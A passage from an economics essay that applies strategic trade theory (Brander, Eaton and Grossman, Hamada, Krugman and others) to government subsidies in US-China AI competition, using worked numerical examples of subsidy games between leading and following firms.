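Buyers gain about 14, because total output rises from 8 to 9.6 and the price falls by 1.6, while the two countries together lose about 9. Brander points out that firms with few competitors tend to produce less than would be best for the world as a whole, so subsidies can raise efficiency even as they hurt the governments that pay them. The national payoff excludes buyers' gains, but many users of American and Chinese AI live in the United States and China, so the model overstates what a subsidy contest would cost those two countries.

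Governments that set subsidies repeatedly may be able to avoid a subsidy contest. Suppose each pays no subsidy as long as the other does the same, and both switch permanently to a subsidy of 2.4 after any breach. A government that cheats gets 18 once and 11.52 in every later round, instead of 16 in every round. It doesn't gain by cheating if it values the next round at least 31% as much as the present one.

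That condition is easy to meet, but the arrangement also requires governments to see each other's subsidies, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a Chinese state fund overpaid for shares in DeepSeek. Governments must also fear later punishment, and a government that thinks the next two years will settle the AI race for good has little reason to.

### If the firms compete on price

Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that the best policy is often a subsidy when firms choose how much to produce, but generally a tax when they choose prices.

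To see why, suppose the firms sell slightly different products to customers who buy a total of 8 units. At equal prices each firm sells 4, and a firm takes one unit of sales from its rival for every 1 by which it undercuts the rival's price. Without any policy, each firm charges 4 above cost and earns 16, as in the output model.

| Policy of government 1 | Markups of firms 1 and 2 | Sales of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1's profit | National payoff | Firm 2's profit |
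|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Tax of 3 per unit | 6 and 5 | 3 and 5 | 9 | 18 | 25 |
| Subsidy of 3 per unit | 2 and 3 | 5 and 3 | 25 | 10 | 9 |

The tax makes firm 1 raise its price, and firm 2, facing less competition, raises its own. The country collects 9 in profit and 9 in tax. A subsidy instead leads both firms to cut prices, because the rival responds to a price cut with one of its own. When firms choose output rather than prices, the rival responds to an expansion by producing less.

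The subsidy still gives firm 1 a lead, with sales of 5 against 3. The firm benefits but its country loses, and the policy that is best for the country leaves the firm behind its rival. So a subsidy produces a lead in both models, but they differ on whether that lead is worth the money.

Eaton and Grossman explain the reversal by comparing how foreign firms actually respond with how the home firm expects them to respond. A firm that chooses its output assumes its rival's output won't change, so it expands too little for its country's good. When firms compete on price instead, the home firm assumes its rival's price won't change and sets its own too low. If the home firm's expectations are right, the best policy is not to intervene.

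The output model fits AI better while data centres are full, and the price model fits better when developers have chips to spare. Customers switch to save money, as Polsia did, and open models increase price competition further because any company with suitable chips can offer the same model.

The type of subsidy probably also matters. Help building a data centre affects capacity, while a discount on each query mainly affects price. Brander concludes that subsidising research and investment is safer than subsidising output, because rivals usually respond to more investment by investing less.

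Neither model works as described if the subsidized firm cannot expand. If firm 1 had only enough chips to make 4 units, a subsidy of 3 per unit would give it 12 and change nothing else, because firm 2 would have no reason to produce less. Chinese developers short of advanced chips may be close to this case.

### Objections to paying

The country's gain of 2 is small next to the 18 it has to spend, so it doesn't take much to wipe it out.

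Taxation is one such cost because it discourages some work and investment. Brander cites estimates that a dollar of public money costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56. At $1.17, the subsidy of 3 per unit costs the country 21.06 instead of 18 and leaves it with 14.94, less than it would have with no subsidy. The best subsidy drops to about 1 per unit, and the gain drops to about 0.3. In this model, no subsidy is worth paying once a dollar costs more than about $1.33, which is near the middle of the estimated range.

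Foreign shareholders, such as MGX in OpenAI and xAI, weaken the case for a subsidy in the same way, because their share of the profit leaves the country. In the model, no subsidy would be worth its cost to the country once foreigners owned a quarter of the firm, even if raising taxes cost nothing extra.

A government could reduce both problems by taking shares in return for its money. A 50% stake in firm 1 would repay the full cost of the subsidy, 18, out of the firm's profit of 36, without changing how much the firm wants to produce. The other owners would keep the remaining 18, more than the 16 they started with.

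Governments also know less about firms' costs than the firms do. In the linear model, the best subsidy rises by 0.5 for each fall of 1 in the home firm's unit cost, so a firm has reason to understate its costs. The model also implies a smaller subsidy for a developer that has fallen behind because its costs are higher, even if the government hopes to rescue it. If firm 1's unit cost were 4 higher than firm 2's, the best subsidy would be 1 per unit instead of 3.

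A model by Qiu, which Brander describes, partly solves the information problem. The government offers a choice of subsidy schemes, designed so that low-cost and high-cost firms pick different ones and reveal their costs. When firms compete on output, this works as well as if the government had already known the costs. Misjudging the size of the subsidy also does fairly little harm in the output model, where any subsidy between 0 and 6 beats none as long as the other government doesn't subsidize and public money costs no more than its face value to raise. Mistaking price competition for output competition does much more harm, as the drop from 16 to 10 shows.

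Another objection is that the supply of some inputs cannot grow quickly. Dixit and Grossman, whose work Brander summarises, studied several industries that draw on the same fixed pool of scientists. When a subsidised firm expands, it takes scientists from other domestic firms, and those firms' foreign rivals gain. AI researchers and advanced chips are similarly scarce. But researchers can move between countries, and Brander cites Ulph and Winters, who found research subsidies attractive because they draw scientists from abroad.

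The number of home firms also matters, because a subsidy open to all of them makes them compete harder with one another, and some of the benefit goes to foreign buyers as lower prices. A general subsidy pays in the linear model with identical firms only if the home firms do not outnumber the foreign ones. American tax relief goes to several leading developers, so it may do less for national profit than the same money spent on one of them.

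The best one-sided subsidy is worth 20 to the firm and 2 to the country, so the firm would spend more on lobbying for it than the country gains. It would also lobby for a subsidy contest that makes the country poorer. Brander reports that most researchers in the field see any attempt to use such policies as "something of a Pandora's box", but he warns against overstating the case against them, since politics distorts policy more in some places than in others. He cites Rodrik's comparison of targeted trade policies in four countries, which found mixed results.

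Estimates for real industries suggest that the gains are modest even when a government chooses the best policy. Venables, also summarised by Brander, fitted models of this kind to nine European industries. The best tariff brought a gain of more than 2.5% of consumption in only one of them, and export subsidies brought smaller gains. The effects on trade and production were large, however. Subsidies seem to change who produces more than they enrich the country that pays for them.

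### When both countries can gain

The prisoner's dilemma can disappear in markets with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Buyers ignore the benefit their purchases bring to other users, so they buy too little. A subsidy that raises output then corrects this shortfall as well as taking business from a rival.

Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, model two firms in different countries that sell to consumers in only one of them. Each government pays part of its own firm's research costs, and the importing country can also tax or subsidise the foreign firm's sales. The firms then choose research and output. The price of firm 1's product is

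p₁ = a + r₁ − (1 − b)q₁ − m q₂,

where r₁ is the quality added by research, b is the strength of the network effect and m measures how closely the products compete. An m of 1 means that they are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and a negative number that people use them together. With a larger b, a firm can sell more without its price falling as far.

When network effects are weak, the subsidy contest leaves the two countries worse off in total, as in the older models. When they are stronger, the importing country can gain more than the exporting country loses. Both countries gain only if network effects are strong and the products are weak substitutes or complements. In the main numerical example, the exporting country gains at m = 0.01 once the network effect, b, is strong enough. At m = 0.25, where the products are still far from identical, it loses at every value of b for which the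 model has a suitable solution.

If the products compete at all, a further condition for both countries to gain is that the importing country subsidises imports as well as its own firm's research. If the products are complements, both countries can gain even with a tax on imports. The case is also stronger for research that improves the product than for research that cuts production costs. For cost-cutting research, there is no combination in which both countries gain under some of the cost assumptions that Hashimzade and Sun tried.

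In this model, when one government increases its research subsidy, the other's best response is also to pay more, whereas in the linear model of output subsidies it is to pay slightly less. Hashimzade and Sun see this pattern of rising subsidies in the successive programmes for semiconductors and electric cars.

Rival AI models probably compete too closely to meet these conditions, at least for routine work of the kind Polsia moved to MiniMax. The United States would also have to help American customers pay for Chinese models. The conditions fit complementary products better. Hashimzade and Sun cite American incentives for foreign chipmakers, whose chips complement American equipment and design tools.

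## Does subsidising the follower erase the leader's advantage?

In the two-firm model, a large enough subsidy to the follower erases the leader's advantage and puts the follower ahead. Balboa and colleagues and Hamada independently analysed the case where two governments set subsidies and one firm then chooses its output before the other. The leader's government does best to pay nothing, while the follower's does best to pay 4 per unit. That subsidy raises the follower's output from 3 to 6, cuts the leader's from 6 to 4, and reduces the leader's profit from 18 to 8.

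Subsidising the follower erases the leader's advantage only if the follower's government commits before the leader does and can afford a very large subsidy. A smaller subsidy lowers the leader's profit but leaves the leader ahead.

### Why the leader's government pays nothing

The governments simultaneously announce per-unit subsidies, s₁ and s₂. Firm 1 then chooses its output, and firm 2 sees that choice and responds.

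When the firms are equal, a subsidy helps the home country because it makes the rival cut output, which the home firm could not do alone. A leader doesn't need a subsidy for this, because when firm 1 chooses an output of 6, it has already accounted for how much firm 2 will cut in response. Firm 1's government has no other way to influence firm 2, whose best response depends on firm 1's output and firm 2's own subsidy, but not on firm 1's subsidy, s₁.

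The same argument in symbols uses R(q₁) for the follower's best response and π₁ for the leader's profit, subsidy included. The leader's national payoff is

W₁ = π₁(q₁, R(q₁), s₁) − s₁q₁.

If government 1 raises s₁ slightly, W₁ changes at the rate

(∂π₁/∂q₁ + ∂π₁/∂q₂ × R′) × dq₁/ds₁ + q₁ − q₁ − s₁ × dq₁/ds₁.

The bracket is what the leader gains from producing a little more once the follower has responded. The leader has already chosen its best output, so this gain is zero (economists call this step the envelope theorem). The two q₁ terms cancel because the firm receives exactly what taxpayers pay. Only −s₁ × dq₁/ds₁ remains. A subsidy makes the firm produce more, so this term is negative when s₁ is above zero and positive when s₁ is below it. The best s₁ is therefore zero, whatever the other government does.

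A firm that chooses its output at the same time as its rival sets only ∂π₁/∂q₁ to zero and ignores the rest of the bracket. A government can exploit that ignored part when the firms are equal.

In the linear model, a subsidy of s₁ per unit to the leader costs its country s₁²/2, so a subsidy of 1 loses 0.5 and a subsidy of 4 loses 8. Modest support for a leader, like the American tax relief on servers, would therefore waste little in this model, but it would also achieve nothing.

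Balboa and colleagues show that the result holds for almost any demand and cost functions, not just straight-line demand, and also when firms set prices. Supasri (2007), in *Endogenous Timing in Trade Policy Games*, modelled sales in one firm's home market instead of a third country. If the exporting firm leads there, its government again does not intervene.

### What the follower's government gains

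With a subsidy of s₂, the follower's best response rises to (12 + s₂ − q₁)/2. The leader anticipates this, so its profit is q₁ × (12 − s₂ − q₁)/2, which is highest at

q₁ = 6 − s₂/2, and the follower then makes q₂ = 3 + 3s₂/4.

The follower's national payoff is its output times the margin before subsidy:

(3 + 3s₂/4) × (3 − s₂/4) = 9 + 3s₂/2 − 3s₂²/16.

This is largest at s₂ = 4.

| Subsidy per unit to follower | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Cost of subsidy | Follower's national payoff |
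|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.75 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 3.75 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 20.25 | 9 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 10.1 | 27.6 | 15.75 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 36 | 24 | 12 |

The follower's country spends 24 to gain 3, and that 24 is nearly as large as the two firms' combined profit of 27 before the subsidy. The leader loses 10, and buyers gain 9.5 because total output rises from 9 to 10. Most of the country's gain comes from the first 2 per unit of subsidy, which cost 9 and bring in 2.25. Raising the subsidy from 3 to 4 per unit costs another 8.25 and brings in less than 0.2.

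The best subsidy is 4 here but was 3 when a single government supported one of two equal firms, because the unsubsidised firm now reacts more strongly. A leader cuts its output by half a unit for each 1 of subsidy to its rival, compared with a third of a unit when the firms choose at the same time. The leader cuts more because it had been producing a lot to keep the follower small, and the subsidy makes that harder.

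Going first has become worthless only if the leader does no better than the same firm would in another role, with both governments still free to pay subsidies.

| | If the firm leads | If both firms choose together | If the firm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit without subsidies | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Profit when governments may subsidise | 8 | 23.04 | 36 |
| National payoff when governments may subsidise | 8 | 11.52 | 12 |

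The ranking reverses. Some of the 23.04 is the home country's own money, but the country is also worse off when its firm leads, getting 8 instead of 11.52.

Yet at any given subsidy, a firm still earns more by leading. If its rival received 4 per unit either way, the firm would earn 8 by leading and about 7.1 by choosing at the same time. The harm to the leader comes from how the governments react. When a firm leads, its own government stops paying and the other government pays 4 per unit instead of 2.4.

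### When one government commits before the other

In the cases so far, the governments set their subsidies at the same time. Hamada also considers the case where one government commits first, and the leader's government then has a reason to subsidise.

If the leader's government announces its subsidy, s₁, in advance, the follower's government does best to reply with a subsidy of 4 − 2s₁/3. Each increase of 1 in s₁ therefore lowers the rival subsidy by 2/3, which no firm can bring about on its own. The leader's government does best to promise 1.5, and the follower's government replies with 3.

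| Order of commitment | Subsidies to leader and follower | Outputs | National payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments together, or the follower's government first | 0 and 4 | 4 and 6 | 8 and 12 |
| Leader's government first | 1.5 and 3 | 6 and 4.5 | 9 and 6.75 |
| Leader's government, leader, follower's government, follower | 0 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |

When its government sets its subsidy first, the leader returns to its old output of 6 and profit of 18, but half of that profit now comes from taxpayers. The follower produces less than the leader but earns more, 20.25, because its subsidy is larger. The leader therefore keeps its lead in output but not in profit. Both countries do worse than they would if neither subsidised, and the leader's country gains only 1 compared with leaving the follower's subsidy unanswered.

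Going first helps a government more when the firms are equal. Hamada finds that the first government then pays a subsidy of 4 and the second pays 2, leaving their countries with 12 and 8. The first country's 12 is also what the follower's country gets when the rival firm leads.

In the last row of the table, which matters most for a developer that is already ahead, the leader commits to its output before the follower's government acts. Because it has already committed to 6 units, a subsidy to the follower cannot make the leader produce less. Without a subsidy, the follower chooses to produce 3 units, which is also the best output for its country, so its government pays nothing and the leader keeps its profit of 18.

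The follower's subsidy therefore works only if it comes before the leader commits to an investment. A credible promise of foreign support can influence a developer that is still deciding on its next data centre. It has much less effect once the data centre is built, at least until the developer has to decide on another.

### When governments choose their moment

In *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1988) designed a simple game to determine who commits first. Each player first announces whether it will act early or late, and must keep to its announcement. If both pick the same period, they act without seeing each other's choice. If they pick different periods, the later player sees what the earlier one did before acting.

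Two equal firms without subsidies each choose whether to move early or late. If its rival moves late, a firm earns 18 by moving early and 16 by moving late. If its rival moves early, it earns 16 by moving early and 9 by moving late. Both firms therefore move early, and neither leads. One firm leads only if something outside the game, such as a head start in research, prevents the other from moving as soon.

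Governments can play the same game with their subsidies. In the table below, firm 1 leads in output, and the leader's national payoff is listed first.

| | Follower's government acts early | Follower's government acts late |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's government acts early | 8, 12 | 9, 6.75 |
| Leader's government acts late | 8, 12 | 8, 12 |

The follower's government is guaranteed 12 if it acts early but could get only 6.75 if it waits. It therefore acts early, and the leader's government can no longer influence it. The result is again 8 for the leader's country and 12 for the follower's. *Second-mover advantage under strategic subsidy policy in a third market model* (Hamada, 2009) also finds that if governments choose when to act, the following firm and its country do better than the leading firm and its country.

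*Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games* (Amir, 1995) uses a counterexample to show that predictions of this kind can fail even when each player's best response always moves in one direction as the rival does more. Each player's payoff must also always move in one direction in response. The linear model meets both conditions, the second because a firm always loses when its rival expands and a country always loses when the other government pays more in subsidies.

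People also play these games differently from how the theory predicts. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, had 70 students play the firms' version for 30 rounds, with predicted profits four times those above. When the computer matched them with a new partner each round, the share of early choices rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten. In fixed pairs, the share stayed near half, although going early was always the better choice in theory.

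The followers' behaviour in that experiment bears more directly on the leader's advantage. In the last ten rounds with changing partners, leaders made 9.3 units on average and followers 9.0, whereas theory predicted 12 and 6. Followers would not cut their output to make room for leaders, and leaders who expanded did worse as a result. If real firms behave like this, the leader's advantage is smaller than theory predicts even before the follower is subsidised.

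In Hamilton and Slutsky's second version, a firm can go early only by committing to an output without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. Here the theory does predict that one firm will lead. Huck, Müller and Normann tested this prediction in *To commit or not to commit* (2002) and found leader-follower outcomes extremely rare.

### Would a firm still choose to lead?

A firm that foresees the subsidy may decide not to lead. In Balboa and colleagues' model, the firm with a new product first decides whether to make the investment that would put it in the lead, such as a research laboratory whose improvements the other firm would copy. The governments then set their subsidies, and the firms produce.

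If the firm leads, it can expect to earn 8. If it gives up the lead, both firms choose their output at the same time, the governments can hold each other to paying no subsidies, and the firm earns 16. If that restraint breaks down, the firm earns 23.04 with its own government's subsidy. Both amounts exceed 8, so the firm turns down the lead.

So the mere prospect of a subsidy can remove a lead. If the governments do restrain themselves, they pay no subsidies, the firms make 4 each, and an observer would find no subsidy that explains why the gap closed.

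In the same example, subsidies reverse the answer to Hamilton and Slutsky's question. If the firms choose whether to move early or late before the governments set their subsidies, both wait, whereas without subsidies both move early. A firm whose rival moves early earns 36 by waiting, more than it would by also moving early. If its rival waits, waiting is still better, because moving early would earn it 8.

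It is hard to imagine a frontier AI developer waiting in order to receive the follower's subsidy. Waiting could lose it customers and the chance to learn from being in front, which the model leaves out because it has only one round. The developer would also have to expect a subsidy large enough to reverse the order, and the AI funding that governments have announced is modest compared with private investment.

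Suppliers can also change the answer. Choi, Lee and Lim (2017) added a company that sells both firms an input for a price per unit plus a fixed fee. In their model, the potential leader chooses to lead, and only one government ends up paying a subsidy. AI developers also depend on a few powerful suppliers, especially chipmakers, so the case for declining the lead looks even weaker.

### Small, capped and expensive subsidies

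The follower produces more than the leader only if the subsidy exceeds 2.4 per unit. At exactly 2.4, both firms produce 4.8 units. The follower's profit passes the leader's at a much lower subsidy, about 1.1 per unit, but that profit includes public money.

Suppose neither government can pay more than 2 per unit. If firm 1 leads, it receives no subsidy, and its country gets 12.5. If the firms choose at the same time, both governments pay the full 2, and firm 1's country gets 12.4. With a cap of 1, the figures are 15.1 and 14.4. For any cap below 2.4, the country is better off when its firm leads. Leading hurts the country only when the follower's government can raise its subsidy well above what it would pay if the firms chose at the same time.

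The firm itself may prefer not to lead. With a cap of 2, it earns 12.5 by leading and about 21.8 by not leading, but not leading earns more only because the firm's own taxpayers would then be paying it. If its government never subsidises anyone, the firm earns 11.1 by not leading, so it prefers to lead.

When a dollar of public money costs more than a dollar, the follower's government has less reason to subsidise. At $1.17 per dollar spent, the lowest estimate Brander cites, the subsidy of 4 would leave the follower's country with 7.9, less than the 9 it gets by paying nothing. The follower's best subsidy drops to about 1.6. The leader then makes 5.2 units and earns 13.6, while the follower makes 4.2 units. The follower overtakes the leader only if a dollar of public money costs less than about $1.09, and above $1.50 its government should pay nothing. Neary, in *Cost Asymmetries in International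 Subsidy Games*, likewise concludes that subsidies are worth paying only when public funds are surprisingly cheap.

Higher costs for the follower reduce its government's best subsidy here too, in line with Neary's findings. Under Hamada's formulas, if each unit costs the follower 1 more than it costs the leader, the best subsidy falls from 4 to 3 per unit, and the leader stays ahead, producing 5 units to the follower's 4.5. Chinese developers using slower chips that need more power are probably in this position.

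The form of the support matters as well as its size. All these results concern a payment for each unit of output. A cash grant, or a generous price for shares, does not change how much the follower wants to produce, so in the model the leader loses nothing. (A developer that could not otherwise afford to expand is a different matter, since the grant might pay for its data centre.)

As with equal firms, a subsidy does not help a follower catch up if it cannot expand, and the leader earns more than before. If a chip shortage limits the follower to 3 units, the leader no longer has to overproduce to limit the follower's output, so it makes 4.5 units and earns 20.25.

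### Products that go together, and firms that set prices

A subsidised rival is a threat only if it sells a substitute. Suppose instead that firm 2 makes something people use with firm 1's product, such as robots controlled by firm 1's AI models. Assume each unit either firm sells raises the price of the other's product by 0.5.

Without subsidies, the leader earns 64.3 in this example and the follower 66.3. The best subsidy for the follower's government is about 1.17 per unit, which raises the leader's profit by 2.5 to 66.8 and the national payoff of the follower's country by 0.3 to 66.6. Balboa and colleagues show that, for complements in general, the leader and its government both welcome the other country's subsidy. The leader's government still pays no subsidy.

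When firms sell substitutes but set prices, the follower's government does best by taxing its firm. In the earlier example of price competition, if firm 1 sets its price first, it adds a markup of 6 and firm 2 undercuts it with a markup of 5. Firm 1 sells 3 units and earns 18, while firm 2 sells 5 units and earns 25, so the follower is better off even without help.

| Policy of the follower's government | Markups of leader and follower | Sales of leader and follower | Leader's profit | Follower's national payoff |
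|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 5 | 3 and 5 | 18 | 25 |
| Tax of 6.67 per unit | 9.33 and 10 | 4.67 and 3.33 | 43.6 | 33.3 |
| Subsidy of 3 per unit | 4.5 and 2.75 | 2.25 and 5.75 | 10.1 | 15.8 |

The tax raises the follower's price, the leader raises its own price in anticipation, and both countries gain at their customers' expense. The example exaggerates the amounts because its customers buy 8 units at any price. The direction of these effects agrees with the general result of Balboa and colleagues, who also find that the firm with the chance to lead now chooses to do so.

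A subsidy would still hurt the leader here. But it would reduce the national payoff of the follower's country by 9.2, so a government that cared only about that payoff would not offer one. If developers compete mainly on price and a government subsidises the trailing one, it probably has another aim, such as security or independence from foreign suppliers.

The conclusion about taxes depends on the market having only two firms. Etro (2011), in *Endogenous Market Structures and Strategic Trade Policy*, found that when new firms can enter a market freely, subsidising exports is always the best policy, whether firms compete on output or on price. Etro's model may better describe the cheaper end of the AI market, since there are dozens of Chinese developers and the barriers to offering an open model are low.

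Buyers' governments can also intervene, though the model places all customers in a third country whose government does nothing. Hamada (2011), in *The Timing of Trade Policy Implementation in a Third Market Model*, lets that country tax imports from two equal firms. If each government must decide whether to intervene, only the importing government does, so neither exporter's government pays a subsidy. If the importing government sets its tariffs first, they exactly cancel the subsidies that follow, and outputs are the same as under free trade. Few countries tax imported AI services today, so this limit on subsidies is mostly hypothetical for now.

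### Why the leader's government cannot threaten to retaliate

Governments with equally matched firms can deter each other from subsidising by threatening to subsidise in return. Balboa and colleagues point out that the leader's government lacks this threat. Its best policy is to pay nothing whether or not the follower's government pays, so its fallback punishment would be to keep paying nothing.

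The leader's government could still subsidise in retaliation after the follower's government has fixed its subsidy, but this would only lose money. Suppose the follower's government has set its subsidy at 4 and the leader's government responds with 2. The follower's country drops from 12 to 5, but the leader's country also drops from 8 to 6. If the follower's government understands this, it will not expect retaliation. The advance promise of 1.5 worked because the follower's government could still adjust its own subsidy in response.

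In principle, a patient government could build a reputation for retaliating at a loss. Balboa and colleagues consider only threats to return to what each government would do in a single round, but more elaborate arrangements can support harsher threats. These arrangements would require the leader's government to keep subsidising its strongest firm for no visible benefit, and to persuade everyone that it would do so again.

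For the leader's government, raising the follower's costs is more practical than matching its subsidy. By Hamada's formulas, if the leader's government can add 2 to the follower's cost per unit, the follower's best subsidy falls to 2, outputs return to 6 and 3, and the leader earns 18 again. American controls on chip exports work roughly this way. Chipmakers lose sales, but unlike a subsidy to the leader, the controls raise the follower's costs, which the leader could not do itself.

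A country can also retaliate in a different market. Suppose there are two equally profitable markets, and each country's firm leads in one and follows in the other. Without subsidies, each country gets 18 + 9 = 27. If each government subsidises its own firm in the market where it follows, each country gets 8 + 12 = 20. Both countries now have something to lose, and each can credibly threaten to subsidise its firm where it follows, because it would like to do so anyway.

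A government that breaks such a truce gains 3 once and then loses 7 in every later round, so it will keep to the truce if it values the next round at least 30% as much as the present one. The truce can hold between markets of different sizes, but if one is more than about three times as profitable as the other, the country that follows in the larger market does better by subsidising in both. The United States might offer restraint in an industry where China leads, such as batteries, in return for Chinese restraint in AI. If both governments expect AI to become far more valuable than batteries, that offer would not be enough to persuade China.

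## What if the lead rests on early entry or sunk investment?

Building a factory is harder to reverse than changing monthly output. When a lead rests on a decision of that kind, the effect of a subsidy to the follower depends on how much of the leader's cost is sunk, meaning the leader could not recover it by stopping. If the follower's government promises the subsidy before the leader has sunk its money, a small amount can take away the whole advantage. After that, a subsidy can still bring the follower in and reduce the leader's profit, but it will rarely drive the leader out, and the country paying for it usually loses.

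### A market with room for one firm

Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, used a hypothetical example of two aircraft makers, Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe. Each decides only whether to produce a new 150-seat plane, and all the customers live elsewhere. A single producer would make a large profit, but if both companies produced the plane, both would lose money. Boeing's profit comes first in each cell.

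| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing produces | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

In Krugman's example, either Boeing or Airbus could end up with the market, depending on which commits to producing first. He gives Boeing the head start. Airbus would then lose 5 if it produced and earn nothing if it stayed out, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

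Now suppose that Europe promises, before Boeing commits, to pay Airbus 10 if it produces, whatever Boeing does.

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing produces | −5, 5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 110 | 0, 0 |

Airbus will now produce whether or not Boeing does. Boeing knows it would lose 5 by producing too, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, and Europe is 100 better off after paying the subsidy. Any promised subsidy above 5 would have worked.

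In the output model, the follower's government spent 24 to gain 3. It gains far more here because the market has room for only one firm, so a payment that changes one decision can win the follower the whole market. The type of payment also matters less. A lump sum did not change the follower's output in that model, but a lump sum that depends on entry can decide whether the follower enters.

### A late promise or a wrong estimate

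Suppose instead that Boeing has already sunk money into the plane when Europe promises the subsidy. If Boeing leaves, it loses that money. If it stays and competes with Airbus, it loses 5. Boeing therefore stays once it has sunk more than 5, a small amount compared with the prize of 100. Airbus enters and earns 5, but only because of a subsidy of 10, so Europe loses 5 overall.

The result also depends on what Boeing would earn in competition with Airbus. In a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, Boeing has lower costs, so it earns 5 if both firms produce and 125 if it produces alone. A European subsidy of 25 brings Airbus in, but Boeing stays because it still earns 5 and would earn nothing if it left.

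| Situation | Who produces | Boeing's profit | Airbus's profit | Europe's national payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | Boeing | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 10, promised before Boeing commits | Airbus | 0 | 110 | 100 |
| Subsidy of 10, promised after Boeing has sunk more than 5 | Both | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Subsidy of 25, Boeing has lower costs | Both | 5 | 20 | −5 |

Boeing still loses its advantage in both of the cases that go wrong for Europe. A government that only wanted to raise its national payoff would regret the subsidy, but one that wanted a domestic aircraft maker for security reasons might be satisfied.

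A government that does not know the payoffs might still gamble on a subsidy. With a gain of 100 if Boeing leaves and a loss of 5 if it stays, the subsidy is worth trying unless Europe is more than 95% sure that Boeing will stay. But that depends on the loss being small. If each firm lost 50 when both competed, Europe would need to promise more than 50, and the gamble would be worth taking only if the chance of Boeing staying were below two-thirds. Too small a promise has no effect, because Airbus stays out and never collects the money.

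America could also protect Boeing by guaranteeing it 10 if Airbus entered. Boeing would then stay, and Europe would lose 5 by subsidising Airbus. Europe would do better not to subsidise, and America would never have to pay. In the output model, the leader's government could also gain by promising a subsidy first, but it had to pay that subsidy. The guarantee works only if America makes it first, because keeping Boeing in the market after Europe has committed would cost America 5. The public backstop that OpenAI's chief financial officer briefly suggested would have been a guarantee of this general type, though it was meant to lower the company's borrowing costs.

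Krugman was sceptical about such policies. He argued that economists had no reliable models of how a few large firms behave towards each other, so a government could not know the payoffs. He added that if a market has room for four or five firms, new entrants compete away most of the profit, and a subsidy mainly gives foreign customers lower prices. The AI market looks more like this, since several American developers and dozens of Chinese ones are selling models at once. Krugman's table would fit AI better if the cost of training the best models rose until the market could support only one or two developers.

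### Subsidies for research

Most investment decisions are about how much to invest. Spencer and Brander studied research subsidies in a game where governments first set subsidies, firms then choose how much research to do, and finally they choose their output. By the last stage, the research is sunk. A firm that has cut its production costs will want to produce more, and its rival, knowing this, does less research and produces less. A research subsidy makes the firm's expansion credible. As with output subsidies, each country has a reason to pay one, but the countries are jointly worse off when both do.

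To add research to the two-firm model, suppose that a firm can cut its unit cost by k if it spends 2.5k². At an output of q, total cost is lowest when k is q/5. But a firm that invests before either firm chooses its output will choose a k one third larger than that, because lower costs also make its rival produce less. When both firms do this, each makes about 4.4 units and earns 15.8. Each would earn 16.5 if both kept k at q/5.

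A research subsidy therefore adds little. The best one in the example raises the home firm's cost reduction from 1.17 to 1.25 and the national payoff by only about 0.01, because the firm was already using its research to put pressure on its rival.

In *Strategic Trade Policies under International Process R&D Competition*, Yang models government research subsidies when one firm leads in both research and output. For firms with competing products, leading is still better than following, unless the products are nearly identical. This reverses the result for output subsidies, where the follower did better.

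In a numerical case of Yang's model, research subsidies leave the leader barely ahead. In this case, a minus c is 12, a cost reduction of k costs k², and each unit the rival sells lowers a firm's price half as much as a unit of its own. Without subsidies, the leader earns 27.4 and the follower 24.5. When both governments choose their best research subsidy, the leader's government pays nothing, as before, and the leader earns 26.7 and the follower 26.6. In the same market with output subsidies and no research, the leader would earn 22.3 and the follower 25.8.

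In Yang's model, the leader still earns less than the 28.3 it would earn if the firms moved together and both received research subsidies, although part of that 28.3 would be public money. Leading remains slightly better for the leader's country, at 26.7 against 26.5.

### Firms that invest to attract a subsidy

In the cases so far, governments set their subsidies before firms invest. Neary and Leahy also consider governments that can commit only for the near future, so firms invest before the government sets the subsidy. A firm then has a reason to over-invest to qualify for more public money.

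The mechanism is easiest to see when only the home government subsidizes its firm. The first version of *Rivalry in Uncertain Export Markets* (Dewit and Leahy 1999) shows that if both firms have already invested, the government's best subsidy per unit is half of the home firm's output. If the home firm cuts its unit cost by 1, its output rises by 1, instead of the two-thirds it would rise under a fixed subsidy, and its subsidy rises by 0.5 per unit. This makes investment more attractive, so the firm cuts its unit cost by twice the amount that would minimize the total cost of producing its output.

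The table applies their formulas to the example in which a cost reduction of k costs 2.5k². Both firms invest before choosing output.

| When the home government sets its subsidy | Subsidy per unit | Outputs, home and foreign | Home firm's profit | Cost of subsidy | National payoff | Foreign firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 4.4 and 4.4 | 15.8 | 0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Before the firms invest | 3.7 | 7.6 and 2.5 | 47.4 | 28.2 | 19.3 | 5.3 |
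| After the firms invest | 4.8 | 9.7 and 1.4 | 55.9 | 46.6 | 9.3 | 1.5 |

A government that waits until its firm has invested pays more in subsidies and gets a lower national payoff than one that decides first. The payoff is 9.3, compared with 15.8 if there were no subsidy. The subsidy is still the government's best choice when it decides, because the investment is already sunk. Only the home firm gains, earning 8.5 more than it would if the government had decided first.

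The foreign firm also over-invests, but it does so because cutting its costs makes it a stronger rival and reduces the subsidy the home government wants to pay. In the example, the foreign firm still does badly because the home firm's extra investment outweighs this effect.

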